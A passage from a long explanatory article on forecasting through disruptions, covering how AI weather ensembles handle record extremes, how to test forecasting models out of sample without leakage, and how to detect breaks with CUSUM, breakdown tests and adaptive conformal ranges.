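For heat, the advantage of AI forecasts grew with the size of the record, whereas a hard cap at the old record should have put them at a growing disadvantage. This is weaker evidence against a cap than it seems, because much of the gain came from avoiding false alarms. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record fell. IFS-ENS forecast deep heat records about eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5, possibly in part because its climate differs slightly from that of ERA5, which supplied the thresholds. Only 28 deep heat records occurred, counting each cell and time separately.

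The results for cold are more convincing in this respect. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than IFS-ENS on the deep cold records that actually happened, and WeatherNext 2 had roughly half the error of IFS-ENS.

When scored against the HRES analysis, the three ensembles trained only on ERA5 generally lost their advantage on heat records as a whole, but mostly regained it on records broken by larger margins. WeatherNext 2, which was further trained on the HRES analysis, did much better than the other three on ordinary temperatures in this comparison.

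Wessel and colleagues studied only heat, up to five days ahead, but they used a much finer grid and checked forecasts mainly against the HRES analysis. They tested WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, the version of GenCast for live use. For records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score was 24% better than that of IFS-ENS, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of records were hotter than all 50 IFS-ENS forecasts, while 9% to 21% were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles.

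A day and a half before London's record temperature on 19 July 2022, every IFS-ENS forecast was too cool, while the AI ensembles still gave substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

Weather services usually correct a raw ensemble before they publish it, so the study also tested a simple correction that shifts the average and adjusts the spread. The correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, cut the share of records above the IFS-ENS range to 9–16%, about the same as for the AI ensembles. Much of the physics-based ensemble's trouble with heat therefore came from a steady bias and too narrow a range. But the correction improved the ensemble's Brier score on records by only 14%, and the corrected ensemble forecast records too often.

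When the team used ERA5 as the ground truth instead, the AI advantage became inconsistent, and IFS-ENS had the better Brier score on records at some lead times. Against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than IFS-ENS three days ahead and 19% better at three and a half days, while WeatherGen was 7% and 16% better. Both analyses use data from these stations, so the check isn't fully independent, but it is the best evidence that the advantage on heat is real.

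### Local records and global ones

AI weather models train on data from the whole globe, so a record-breaking local temperature may still fall within the range of their training data. A temperature that is new for London, for example, may be ordinary in Madrid. To test extrapolation directly, researchers have to remove strong events from the training data for every region.

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI model could forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data. They used FourCastNet, an earlier model that takes relatively little computing power to train. They removed every training sample with a tropical air pressure below 988 hPa, which excluded roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and took out a quarter of the data. For comparison, they trained other copies on the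 full data and on data with a random quarter removed but all the strong cyclones kept. They then tested the copies on 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 with pressures below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5.

The copies trained on strong cyclones forecast how storms strengthened fairly well, though they somewhat underestimated it. In forecasts from the copies trained without them, strengthening slowed sharply near the 988 hPa limit, and the pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already past the limit, these copies predicted it would weaken. Yet all the copies did about equally well on ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and storm tracks, so the usual scores did not reveal the failure.

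The copies differed only in their training data. They had the same design and were tested on the same storms, so neither squared error nor the forecaster's dilemma can easily explain this result. The experiment's main weakness is that it covers one older model and one type of weather.

In another version of the experiment, Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data for only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. The model could still forecast many Category 5 storms in that ocean. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics stayed in the training data throughout but did not help the model forecast Category 5 storms, probably because different physical processes drive those systems.

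*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "translocation" for this kind of learning from similar events elsewhere. It examines the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024, which brought 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The most in the local training data was 33 mm. Five days ahead, GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model, AIFS, forecast a peak of more than 50 mm, while FuXi's forecast stayed below 33 mm. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. The team found signs that the models had learned from those storms, and no signs that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai. The team did not retrain the models without the other storms, so the evidence for translocation is less direct than in the cyclone experiment.

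The good results for 2022 are therefore compatible with the failure on cyclones. AI ensembles can forecast many local records, at least for temperature, but Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that a new local record may resemble conditions the model has seen elsewhere. Forecasting an event stronger than any of its type in the global record is a different problem, and the cyclone experiment is the best evidence on it.

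### Wind and longer lead times

The AI models are still weakest at forecasting wind. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared AI ensembles with IFS-ENS on 178 tropical cyclones. For 2025, FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast a storm's position better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of the 41 storms they could score. But FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest winds at short and medium lead times, while IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis.

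The training data may be part of the problem. ERA5 underestimates cyclone winds, and both models' storms stayed close to ERA5 in strength even after further training on the HRES analysis. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes a model trained on a dedicated cyclone database as well as on atmospheric analyses. It forecast storm intensity better than specialised regional models, even though its input grid was coarser than those of global models. Better data can evidently correct much of the problem, but this result doesn't show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in the database.

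The AI ensembles' advantage also shrinks with lead time. On heat records it fell from 18–34% two days ahead to 2–10% ten days ahead, and neither study of 2022 covered longer lead times. Even if an AI ensemble scores better than IFS-ENS, its ten-day forecast of a record may not be good enough to act on. The wind results are also of limited use to a builder, because Van Velthoven and colleagues used two snapshots a day on a grid with cells about 170 km wide at the equator, which can't show the gusts that stop a crane.

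## What can out-of-sample testing reveal before a disruption?

The cyclone experiment tested the model on storms stronger than any in its training data, which exposed a weakness that its usual scores had not shown. Any forecaster can run a similar check on past records, called an out-of-sample test, by fitting a model to some cases and measuring its error on others. The weaknesses this test can reveal depend on which cases the forecaster holds back.

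### Four ways to hold back data

Suppose a contractor has records of 100 finished projects, and the latest 20 began during a shortage of materials.

For a random split, the contractor shuffles the projects, fits the model to 80 of them and measures its error on the other 20. A common variant, k-fold cross-validation, divides the projects into, for example, ten groups and holds back each group in turn, so every project gets tested once. Both methods measure how well the model forecasts another project from the same mix of conditions. But shuffling puts projects from the shortage in both the fitting data and the test data. The model then forecasts a project that began in May 2021 using the final delays of projects from April and June, which nobody knew in May 2021.

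In a single split by date, the contractor picks a cutoff, such as the end of 2018, fits the model to projects that had finished by then and forecasts the ones that started later. This measures how a model built at the cutoff would have done in the following years. The result depends heavily on the cutoff, which determines whether the test period contains a break.

A rolling-origin test repeats the split by date many times:

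1. Fit the model to everything known at the end of 2015.
2. Forecast the projects that start in the next quarter, and compare the forecasts with the eventual outcomes.
3. Move the date forward by a quarter, refit the model and forecast again.

The contractor can then see how the error varies over time and how quickly refitting reduces it after a break. The seven Michigan highway forecasts described earlier came from a test of this kind. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that takes less computation, in which the forecaster keeps the same fitted model and moves only the forecast date. This version measures how the model's accuracy changes over time if nobody refits it.

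The last design holds back a whole group, such as every project in one region, for one client or from one regime. It measures how accurately the model forecasts under conditions missing from its training data. For example, the contractor could hold back all projects from the recession of 2008–2010 and train on those from before and after. The errors would show how much the model depends on having recessions in its training data, although nobody could have made these forecasts in 2008 because they use later data.

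### How an average can hide a failure

Suppose a model misses the 80 older projects by 10 days on average and the 20 newer ones by 60. The average error over all 100 projects is

$$\frac{80 \times 10 + 20 \times 60}{100} = 20 \text{ days}$$

If the shortage continues, every new project will resemble the 20 newer ones, so a contractor who expects errors of about 20 days will face errors of about 60.

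The average can also lead the contractor to choose the wrong model. A second model that misses the older projects by 18 days and the newer ones by 30 has an average error of 20.4 days. It ranks slightly below the first model, although its errors during the shortage are half as large.

Reporting the error for each period separately solves most of this problem. Yao and colleagues, for instance, report each model's performance in its worst period as well as its average. But the average error for a short period is less certain. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 40 days, the average over 20 projects has a standard error of about 9 days. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all 20 projects went through the same shortage.

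### Leakage in project data

Leakage means training or testing a model with information that nobody would have had when making the forecast. It makes a model look more accurate than it will be in practice. Project data are especially prone to leakage because projects last for years and overlap.

Suppose a contractor wants to test a forecast for project B, made when B starts in March 2021. Project A runs from January 2020 to December 2022. Splitting the data by start date puts A in the training data together with its final delay, which nobody knew until 21 months after the forecast. If the same shortage delayed both projects, A's outcome reveals much of B's. To prevent this, the contractor should train only on projects that had finished by March 2021. This leaves out the slowest recent projects, but a model in real use would lack them too.

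Revised figures cause a less obvious kind of leakage. Suppose a statistics office first reports that material prices rose by 2% in a quarter and revises this to 5% a year later. If the contractor downloads the index today and uses it to test a forecast from that quarter, the model has information about the price surge that was not available at the time. A fair test uses the figures as the office first published them.

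Leakage can also occur when a forecaster updates a model during a test. In June 2021, a contractor who forecasts a year ahead can check only the forecasts made in June 2020 or earlier. A test that corrects the model in July 2021 with the error of the June 2021 forecast uses an outcome from June 2022. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* cites earlier work on this delay between forecast and outcome, and notes that methods that update the model often perform worse when the test accounts for it.

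*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the general rule that a forecast may depend only on information available before the decision. To apply the rule to project data, the contractor needs to know both the date each figure describes and when it became available, so a table that keeps only the latest version of each figure isn't enough.

### How construction researchers test their models

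Most published models of project cost and duration have not been tested this way. Ottaviani, Ballesteros-Pérez and Narbaev (2025), in *Automated machine learning pipeline for robust project cost and duration forecasting*, list 26 earlier studies that used machine learning to forecast the final cost or duration of projects already under way. Nine used a single split into training and test data, seven used k-fold cross-validation, and the list gives no such test for the other ten. It doesn't mention any split by date, though some of the nine single splits may have been by date. Four of the 26 studies used data from only one project.

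Ottaviani and colleagues tested their own models on 50 construction projects, mostly in Belgium, the Netherlands and Italy, by holding back one project at a time and training on the other 49. Holding back whole projects prevents leakage, because the data contain 19 rows for each project, one for every 5% of progress, all with the same final cost. If they had split the rows at random, a model could have learned a project's final cost from its training rows and repeated it for its test rows.

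But the test doesn't follow chronological order. The project codes run from 2011 to 2019, so a model forecasting one of the earliest projects has been trained on the latest. The test therefore measures how well the models transfer to another project under similar conditions. It can't show how accurate their forecasts would have been during the pandemic, which the data probably don't include.

Even under these conditions, machine learning improved the forecasts only slightly. The team tried 60 models, two versions each of 30 techniques. The best duration forecasts were off by an average of 12.5% of the planned duration, compared with 12.7% for a standard formula that assumes the remaining work will go to plan. For cost, the errors were 3.9% and 4.2% of the budget. Some of this small advantage may be luck, because the researchers picked the best models on the same projects they used to measure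 the error.

Reviews of the field do not always record how researchers tested their models. *A Brief Review of Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Conceptual Cost Estimation* (Ottaviani, De Marco and colleagues, 2024) compared techniques across 49 studies of early cost estimates. It ranked gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, as the technique that most often outperformed the others. The review counted which error measures the studies used (mean absolute percentage error was the most common, with 19 uses) but did not report how each study chose its test cases. A technique's high rank could therefore come mainly from studies that split their data at random.

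Studies of construction price indices test on later periods more often than studies of project tables do. Aydinli, for example, tested on two later periods, one calm and one turbulent. An index is already in date order, so researchers naturally split it by date. They can easily shuffle a table of projects, which has no such obvious order, without noticing that they are no longer testing on later data.

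### Measured losses across a break

A test on flu forecasts shows roughly how much accuracy a model can lose. The calibration study cited above trained three neural networks on US records of flu-like illness from 2009 to 2020, then tested them on held-back data from the same period and on data from 2021 to 2026. The table shows the mean absolute error for forecasts 24 weeks ahead.

| Network | 2009–2020 | 2021–2026 | Ratio |
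|---|---|---|---|
| TCN, which looks for local patterns in the series | 1.67 | 4.54 | 2.7 |
| Autoformer, which looks for repeating patterns | 1.28 | 2.79 | 2.2 |
| GPT4TS, which adapts a language model | 0.97 | 1.32 | 1.4 |

The ratios also depend on the horizon. At 48 weeks, Autoformer's error rose by only about 30%, partly because it was already high in the earlier period.

The comparison doesn't include a naive forecast, so it can't show how much of the increase came from outdated models and how much from flu becoming harder to predict by any method. It also doesn't cover the first weeks of the pandemic. By 2021 the disruption was well under way, and the networks used the latest 24 weeks of data for each forecast.

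The same study also held out a location instead of a time period, training the networks on data from one electricity transformer in China and testing them on another in the same province. On the first transformer, TCN had a smaller error than Autoformer when forecasting 24 hours ahead (0.46 against 0.51). On the second, TCN's error rose to 2.51 and Autoformer's to 1.12. Choosing the more accurate model on the first transformer would have meant using the less accurate one on the second.

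### Train delays in the Netherlands

The choice of inputs can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Predicting Delayed Train Trajectories on the Dutch Railway Network*, Bao, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026) divided the network into links between consecutive stops. For each month from 2019 to 2024, they predicted which links would have more than about 26% of their trains late or cancelled. They trained models on data from one month and tested them on other data from that month and on data from later months.

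The main score was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad links that the model labels as bad and the share of good links that it labels as good. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives the results for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

| Inputs | Same month | Later months |
|---|---|---|
| Network structure, such as the distances and connections between stations | 0.646 | 0.595 |
| Weather | 0.638 | 0.499 |
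| All inputs, including traffic volumes | 0.702 | 0.563 |

The model with all the inputs did best when tested on the same month, but in later months it did worse than the model using only network structure. Researchers relying on the same-month test would have had reason to add inputs that made later forecasts less accurate.

Weather changes from month to month much more than the network does. The distribution of the weather inputs changed significantly in 85% of comparisons between consecutive months, compared with only 7% for the network inputs. Soil temperature, for example, varies little between Dutch stations in a given month but a lot between seasons. A model trained on January might learn that links near stations at 5°C have more delays than those near stations at 4°C, which is useless in July. Part of the loss therefore comes from training on a single month, and a model trained on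 several full years might do better. But the weather model did no better than guessing in later months even though the researchers gave it the weather that actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

Whether the network inputs lost any accuracy depends on how the results are averaged. In the table, which pools all the months, the score fell by about 0.05. But when Bao and colleagues compared the scores month by month, they found no significant decline for the tree-based models. A likely reason is that the share of bad links varied between 10% and 90% from month to month. A model that labels every link bad in a month when 90% are bad, and every link good in a month when 10% are bad, scores 0.9 on the two months pooled but 0.5 on each month separately. A model tested on its own month has this advantage because its training data reflect how common delays were. In another version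 of the experiment, which divided the links at random, the network inputs did lose accuracy in the monthly comparison.

A naive forecast that repeated each link's label from the previous month scored 0.808, higher than any of the models, even in the same month. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models did not use past delays as inputs and many of their tests were more than one month ahead. But a railway planning only one month ahead would do better to reuse the previous month's labels than to use the models.

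### What the benchmarks add

Two older benchmarks measured such losses across many tasks. Yao and colleagues found the average 20% drop mentioned earlier with both of their test designs. One split the data once by date, and the other refit the model at each date and tested it on the next few periods. In one task, they trained on American school yearbook photos from before 1970 and tested on later ones. They left out sudden changes, so the 20% is not an estimate of the damage such a change would cause.

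Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, held back whole groups from training in 15 tasks. Accuracy fell by between about 1 percentage point, for predicting incomes in an unfamiliar region, and 34 points, for predicting pupils' answers in unfamiliar schools. They chose only tasks with a significant loss, so the benchmark can't show how often a new group causes no such loss.

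Across the tasks and 19 methods tested, models that did well on familiar groups usually did well on unfamiliar ones too. Accuracy on familiar groups, together with the change in how common each outcome was, explained 99% of the variation in accuracy on unfamiliar groups. This helps explain a loss of accuracy after a disruption, but a forecaster doesn't know beforehand how much more common delays will become.

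Later work gives less support to model rankings from random splits. *TabReD* (2024) found that models ranked differently on random splits than on date-based ones. Gradient-boosting models did relatively better on random splits, possibly because they benefited from leakage between neighbouring dates.

Researchers usually set aside part of the training data to choose a model's settings. Splitting by date for this purpose, as well as for the final test, can worsen results. For tabular data, *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) found that setting aside the most recent part generally led to worse results than setting aside a random part. One reason the study examines is training lag, which occurs because the model learns only from older cases when the latest data is set aside. A forecaster can avoid this by tuning on a random part of the training data and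 keeping a later period for the final test.

### When a pretrained model already knows the test period

Time-series foundation models, such as Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, are large neural networks trained on many series from many fields. They can forecast a new series without further training. Testing them on past data is difficult because their training data may include the test period, a form of leakage known as contamination.

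Meyer and colleagues traced how 22 of these models used 401 datasets and found that only 6% of the datasets had never been used to train any of them. Overlaps are hard to spot because researchers rename, rescale and combine datasets. For example, one set of electricity records circulates under at least three names. *It's TIME* (2026) adds that contamination is probably harder to detect in time series than in text, because a reader can't recognise a column of numbers by its meaning.

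Related series in the training data can leak information about the test period even when the test series itself is left out. Meyer's team trained two versions of a small network on data that differed only in whether seven stock indices ended in December 2019 or December 2020. Both versions then forecast the S&P 500, an American index excluded from both training sets, through the crash of early 2020. Up to 1 May, the average error was about 190 with the longer indices and 217 with the shorter ones. After that, the two versions were almost equally accurate. The longer indices helped in eight of ten runs, although they made up only 7 of the 484 training series.

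The effect was larger in an earlier experiment on public transport in Madrid, which the same paper describes. The researchers forecast metro use without any metro data in training. When they extended the bus, train and road data through the test period, the error fell from 439 to 248.

Suppose a contractor holds back all the construction projects in one region to test a forecasting model, but trains it on projects from other regions during the same shortage. The model can learn about the shortage from those projects, so its test error will be smaller than its error would have been when the shortage began. To test how the model would handle a new disruption, the contractor has to hold back data from the shortage period in every region.

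Meyer and colleagues conclude that test data should be new and should start after the latest training data of every model in the comparison. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) ran such a test in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, comparing six pretrained models with seven other methods on data from 2026, after all the models were released. The pretrained models won on five of seven groups of series. On Danish electricity data, a simple statistical method called Theta ranked first, though the difference from most of the pretrained models wasn't significant. On exchange rates, no method was distinguishable from any other, including a seasonal naive forecast.

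The largest gain was on weekly visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best pretrained model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. Wikipedia visits also make up most of TimesFM's training data. TimesFM's lead over Chronos was much larger on Wikipedia than elsewhere, which suggests that training on this kind of data helped even though the dates were new. The same gain may not carry over to a contractor's forecasts of project delays, which few public datasets cover.

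The pretrained models' ranges were also too narrow. On the electricity data, their 80% ranges contained only 62% to 69% of outcomes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi used only one start date for each group, so their test doesn't show how the models' accuracy changes over time.

The strictest approach is a live test, such as the benchmark *Impermanent* (2026), which collects each model's forecasts before the outcomes exist and scores them as the data arrive. A less demanding approach is to test on old and new data side by side, as *Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) does with a well-known competition dataset from 2014 and prices from 2025.

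In a live test, researchers issue forecasts before the outcomes are known, so they cannot adjust the model to fit those outcomes. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of carbon emissions from Nordic electricity, distinguishes its main test from a live one. The test hours came after the models' release, but the researchers produced the forecasts once the outcomes were known. They also keep a separate log of forecasts issued while most of the outcomes are still unknown. The drawback of a live test is that it contains no disruption until one happens.

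### Stress tests on earlier crises

Forecasters can test a model before the next disruption by running it through a past one. For an earlier steel shortage, a contractor would start with only the data available in the month before it began, then forecast through the shortage, refitting the model as often as in normal use. The contractor would record the first error, how long the error took to return to normal and how many outcomes fell inside the forecast ranges.

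A replay like this can distinguish between models that look equally good in calm years. Two models might both miss by 60 days when the shortage begins, but one might recover after two months and the other after a year. The contractor could also find out whether a naive forecast would have done better, or whether the necessary data would have arrived in time. Aydinli's rankings changed between the two periods, which showed that testing on calm years is a poor substitute for such a replay.

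The replay can't show how large an unprecedented break will be. In the contractor's rule from earlier, a shortage adds 60(1 − m) days, where m is the availability of materials. If m never fell below 0.8 in past shortages, none of them added more than 12 days. A model that omits m would show an extra error of at most 12 days in every replay, then miss by 60 days when m falls to 0. Someone who had recorded m could extrapolate to 60 days, but the replay can't test whether the relationship stays linear below 0.8. If the records contain no shortage, even a rolling-origin test over twenty years would show no extra error.

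A crisis of one kind may also be a poor test of how a model will perform in another. The recession of 2008 mainly reduced demand for building work, whereas the shortages of 2021 reduced the supply of materials. A model adjusted to do well in 2008 might lower its cost forecasts at early signs of trouble, which would have been the wrong response in 2021.

Few past crises are available for testing. Monthly forecasts through a two-year crisis give 24 errors, but they all come from one event. A model with a 50% chance of failing badly in any given crisis would still pass tests on three independent past crises one time in eight.

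Hindsight makes a replay of a past disruption easier to pass, because an analyst who knows that lockdowns and steel prices mattered in 2020 may choose inputs accordingly. A pretrained model's training data may also include the crisis itself, which would make the replay worthless. The contractor should score calm periods too, because scoring only disruptions would favour a model that always predicts trouble, a problem known as the forecaster's dilemma.

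Despite these limits, stress tests are worth running because a model that fails in a mild shortage with familiar causes will probably fail in a severe one. Doing well in a test is much weaker evidence that a model will do well in the next disruption. A contractor setting aside money or time for that disruption should treat the worst forecast error from past crises as the minimum to plan for.

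## How can a break be noticed while the model is in use?

A forecaster can monitor a model's inputs, its errors, and how often outcomes fall within its prediction intervals, the ranges it gives for likely outcomes. Only the inputs can be checked before the outcomes are known. A builder's merchant knows today's orders but can't compute the forecast's error until the goods arrive, and a contractor may wait years for a project to finish.

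| What to watch | Available before outcomes? | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Yes | Covariate shift, and label shift that changes the mix of inputs | Concept shift |
| Average error | No | Any shift that biases the forecasts | Errors that cancel out, or grow equally in both directions |
| Share of outcomes inside the range | No | Bias and larger errors in either direction | Changes too small to push outcomes out of the range |

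The first sign of a concept shift such as the new customs check is a late delivery. Label shift is easier to see. In the earlier example, the number of absentees rose from 59 to 95 when a rival firm hired away 100 workers, although this count can't show whether more people are leaving or more are ill.

Inputs also change routinely, without any break. An alarm on the weather inputs in the Dutch railway study would have gone off most months.

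Checking only the average error can miss bias that appears in particular conditions. Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Calibration of Time-Series Forecasting* that a neural network's forecasts of illness were unbiased overall but biased at certain points in the seasonal cycle. Their detector measures how much knowing the context, such as the season, helps predict the error. It identified the cases that needed correction with 89.3% accuracy, but it does not account for unrecorded contexts, such as a sudden change of policy.

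It takes time to judge whether too many outcomes are falling outside the forecast range. A perfectly calibrated 90% range misses an average of 2 outcomes in 20, but it has a 13% chance of missing at least 4.

### Adding up errors with CUSUM

The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, comes from quality control in factories. It adds up errors so that a run of moderate ones can raise an alarm:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + e_t - k)$$

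Here $e_t$ is the latest error (actual minus forecast), and the alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting k each time keeps ordinary errors from accumulating. The sum can't fall below zero, so a run of early finishes doesn't delay a later alarm. Users generally set k to half the shift they want to catch quickly, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter.

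Suppose a contractor finishes one project a month, and its forecast errors have a standard deviation of 10 days. It sets k = 5 to catch a shift of 10 days, and it chooses h = 40. From month 6, slow deliveries add 15 days to every project.

| Month | Error (days) | Calculation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −8 | 0 − 8 − 5 = −13 | 0 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 + 12 − 5 | 7 |
| 4 | −4 | 7 − 4 − 5 = −2 | 0 |
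| 5 | 6 | 0 + 6 − 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 18 | 1 + 18 − 5 | 14 |
| 7 | 9 | 14 + 9 − 5 | 18 |
| 8 | 24 | 18 + 24 − 5 | 37 |
| 9 | 12 | 37 + 12 − 5 | 44: alarm |

The alarm comes in the fourth month of the shift. No single error reached 30 days (three standard deviations), so a rule that flagged only errors of that size would have raised no alarm. The sum was last at zero in month 4, which gives a rough start date for the shift. To catch projects that finish earlier than forecast, the contractor would run another sum with the signs of the errors reversed.

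A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays real ones. The next table gives the averages for k = 5, assuming that errors are independent and follow a bell curve.

| Threshold h | Months between false alarms | Months to notice a 5-day shift | 10-day shift | 20-day shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 39 | 10.0 | 4.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 118 | 17.4 | 6.4 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 335 | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
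| 50 | 931 | 38.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |

Raising h from 30 to 50 makes false alarms about eight times rarer, but a 10-day shift then takes four more months to notice. A threshold that gives one false alarm in 335 months would still give a retailer that watches 1,000 products about three a month. Real forecast errors are also often correlated. Year-ahead forecasts made in successive months share most of the same surprises, so false alarms would come more often than the table shows. The delays are counted from the first outcome after the break. If the forecasts look a year ahead, the first error from a forecast made after the break arrives a year later.

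The best threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, point out that common tests implicitly give high priority to avoiding false alarms, so they have little power to detect real breakdowns in small samples. They propose considering the consequences of a missed break for policy when setting the false-alarm rate. A contractor could do the same, since checking a few supplier contracts after a false alarm costs far less than bidding for a year at the wrong price.

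### Asphalt prices in Georgia

*Examining the Impact of COVID-19 on Unit Bid Price* (2024) applied CUSUM to contractors' bid prices for recycled asphalt on highway maintenance projects in the US state of Georgia. The researchers fitted a spline, a smooth curve that follows the price trend, and then ran CUSUM on the differences between the prices and the curve. They found a prominent shift in the mean in 2021, about a year after the pandemic began.

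Much of the rule's one-year delay in detecting a break was probably the time the pandemic took to reach prices, because asphalt prices rose steeply in 2021. In the inland Carolinas, next to Georgia, asphalt went from about $346 a ton in January to $450 in July, a 30% rise, according to the Federal Highway Administration's table *Average Monthly Asphalt Prices for 2021*. An agency watching only bid prices in 2020 may have had little change to detect.

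The study also used past prices. A curve fitted to the whole period uses later prices to define the trend, which were not available at the time, and a flexible curve can absorb part of the shift it is meant to expose. The result shows that CUSUM can find a break in construction prices, but not how soon it would have raised an alarm in live use.

### A test for forecast breakdown

CUSUM needs a normal level of error to compare with. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, take it from the model's fit to its own training data. Their "surprise loss" is the loss on a new forecast minus the average loss in training. If the model still works as expected, surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

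$$t = \frac{\sqrt{n}\ \times\ \text{average surprise loss}}{\hat\sigma}$$

where n is the number of new forecasts and $\hat\sigma$ measures how much the losses vary. A value above 1.645 signals a breakdown, with a 5% chance of a false alarm.

Suppose a model's squared errors averaged 100 over a long training record. Over the next 16 months they average 160, with a standard deviation of 120. Then t = √16 × (160 − 100) / 120 = 2, and the forecaster concludes that the model has broken down. Models usually fit their training data a little better than new data even without a break, so Giacomini and Rossi also derive a correction for this overfitting.

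The breakdown test ignores changes in the inputs that don't harm the forecasts. In one simulation, the relation between input and outcome never changed, but the input was the actual US unemployment rate, which had varied a lot. An established test for structural breaks wrongly found a change in the relation every time, while the breakdown test correctly found the model reliable. Tests for structural breaks are better at finding permanent changes, but the breakdown test can do better when breaks recur. On real data, the breakdown test found some evidence of a breakdown in forecasts of US inflation based on unemployment.

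Detecting a breakdown doesn't identify its cause. Suppose the contractor's forecast errors used to average zero, with a standard deviation of 10 days. The average squared error doubles from 100 to 200 if every project finishes 10 days later than before, but also if the average stays the same and the standard deviation rises to about 14 days. In the first case, the contractor should add 10 days to its forecasts. In the second, it should keep them and widen the range. Rossi (2022) also notes in *Forecasting in the Presence of Instabilities* that a change in a model's coefficients is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasting performance to change.

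### Ranges that widen after a miss

Conformal prediction builds a range from a model's past errors. If 90% of those errors were no larger than 16 days, the 90% range is the forecast plus or minus 16 days. The method works with any model, but a break violates its requirement that old and new cases be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the range after every outcome:

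$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here α is the target share of misses, such as 0.1, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. The next range is wide enough to contain a share $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of past errors. With a step size γ of 0.05, one miss lowers $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to 0.055, so the next range must contain 94.5% of past errors. Each hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.005, so nine hits undo one miss. After three misses in a row, $\alpha_t$ is below zero and the range becomes infinite.

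Gibbs and Candès prove that, whatever process generates the data, the share of misses over T forecasts stays close to the target:

$$\left|\,\text{share of misses}-\alpha\,\right| \le \frac{1}{T}\left(1+\frac{A}{\gamma}\right)$$

Here A is the larger of the starting value $\alpha_1$ and $1-\alpha_1$. The bound needs no assumption about breaks, but it is loose over short periods. With their step size of 0.005 and a starting value of 0.1, the right-hand side is 181/T, so it guarantees a miss rate between 0% and 20% only after 1,810 forecasts. That is about seven years of daily stock prices, or 150 years of monthly forecasts. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 190 forecasts but makes the range fluctuate more.

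Because the guarantee covers only the average, 100 misses in 1,000 forecasts could all fall within one shortage. It also doesn't limit the width of the ranges, so a forecaster who gave an infinite range nine times out of ten and an empty one the tenth time would hit the 90% target exactly. In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès acknowledge a related criticism that the method may reach its target because ranges that are too wide offset others that are too narrow.

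The central forecast also stays wrong. In the steel shortage, the contractor's model predicted a delay of 50 days, but the actual delay was 110. A symmetric range around 50 that includes 110 must also extend down to −10, which accurately reflects the model's error but is little help in planning a project.

Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the volatility of 12 stocks, and for all 12 its ranges contained the actual volatility close to the targeted 90% of the time throughout. They plotted the four stocks for which a fixed α failed most clearly, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae, whose volatility in the 2008 crisis often fell outside the fixed method's ranges. However, they averaged the adaptive method's success rate over 500 trading days around each date, so ten extra misses in a row would lower it by only two percentage points.

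The right step size depends on how fast conditions change, which is not known in advance. The follow-up runs eight step sizes side by side and favours those that have done best recently. In a simulation where small jumps gave way to large ones, it adapted faster than an earlier method that weighted all history about equally. It did slightly worse when nothing changed.

All of this works less well when outcomes arrive late. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that if outcomes arrive τ steps after the forecast, the bound becomes roughly τ times as large. For monthly forecasts made a year ahead, τ is 12, so 150 years becomes 1,800. In the paper's simulations of abrupt shifts, longer delays made the temporary drop in coverage deeper, though not consistently longer. To avoid waiting for misses, *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting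 with Change Points* (2025) models switches between several states and keeps separate ranges for each. That should help with regimes that recur, but the model has no state for a new kind of disruption.

### Did the inputs change, or the relation?

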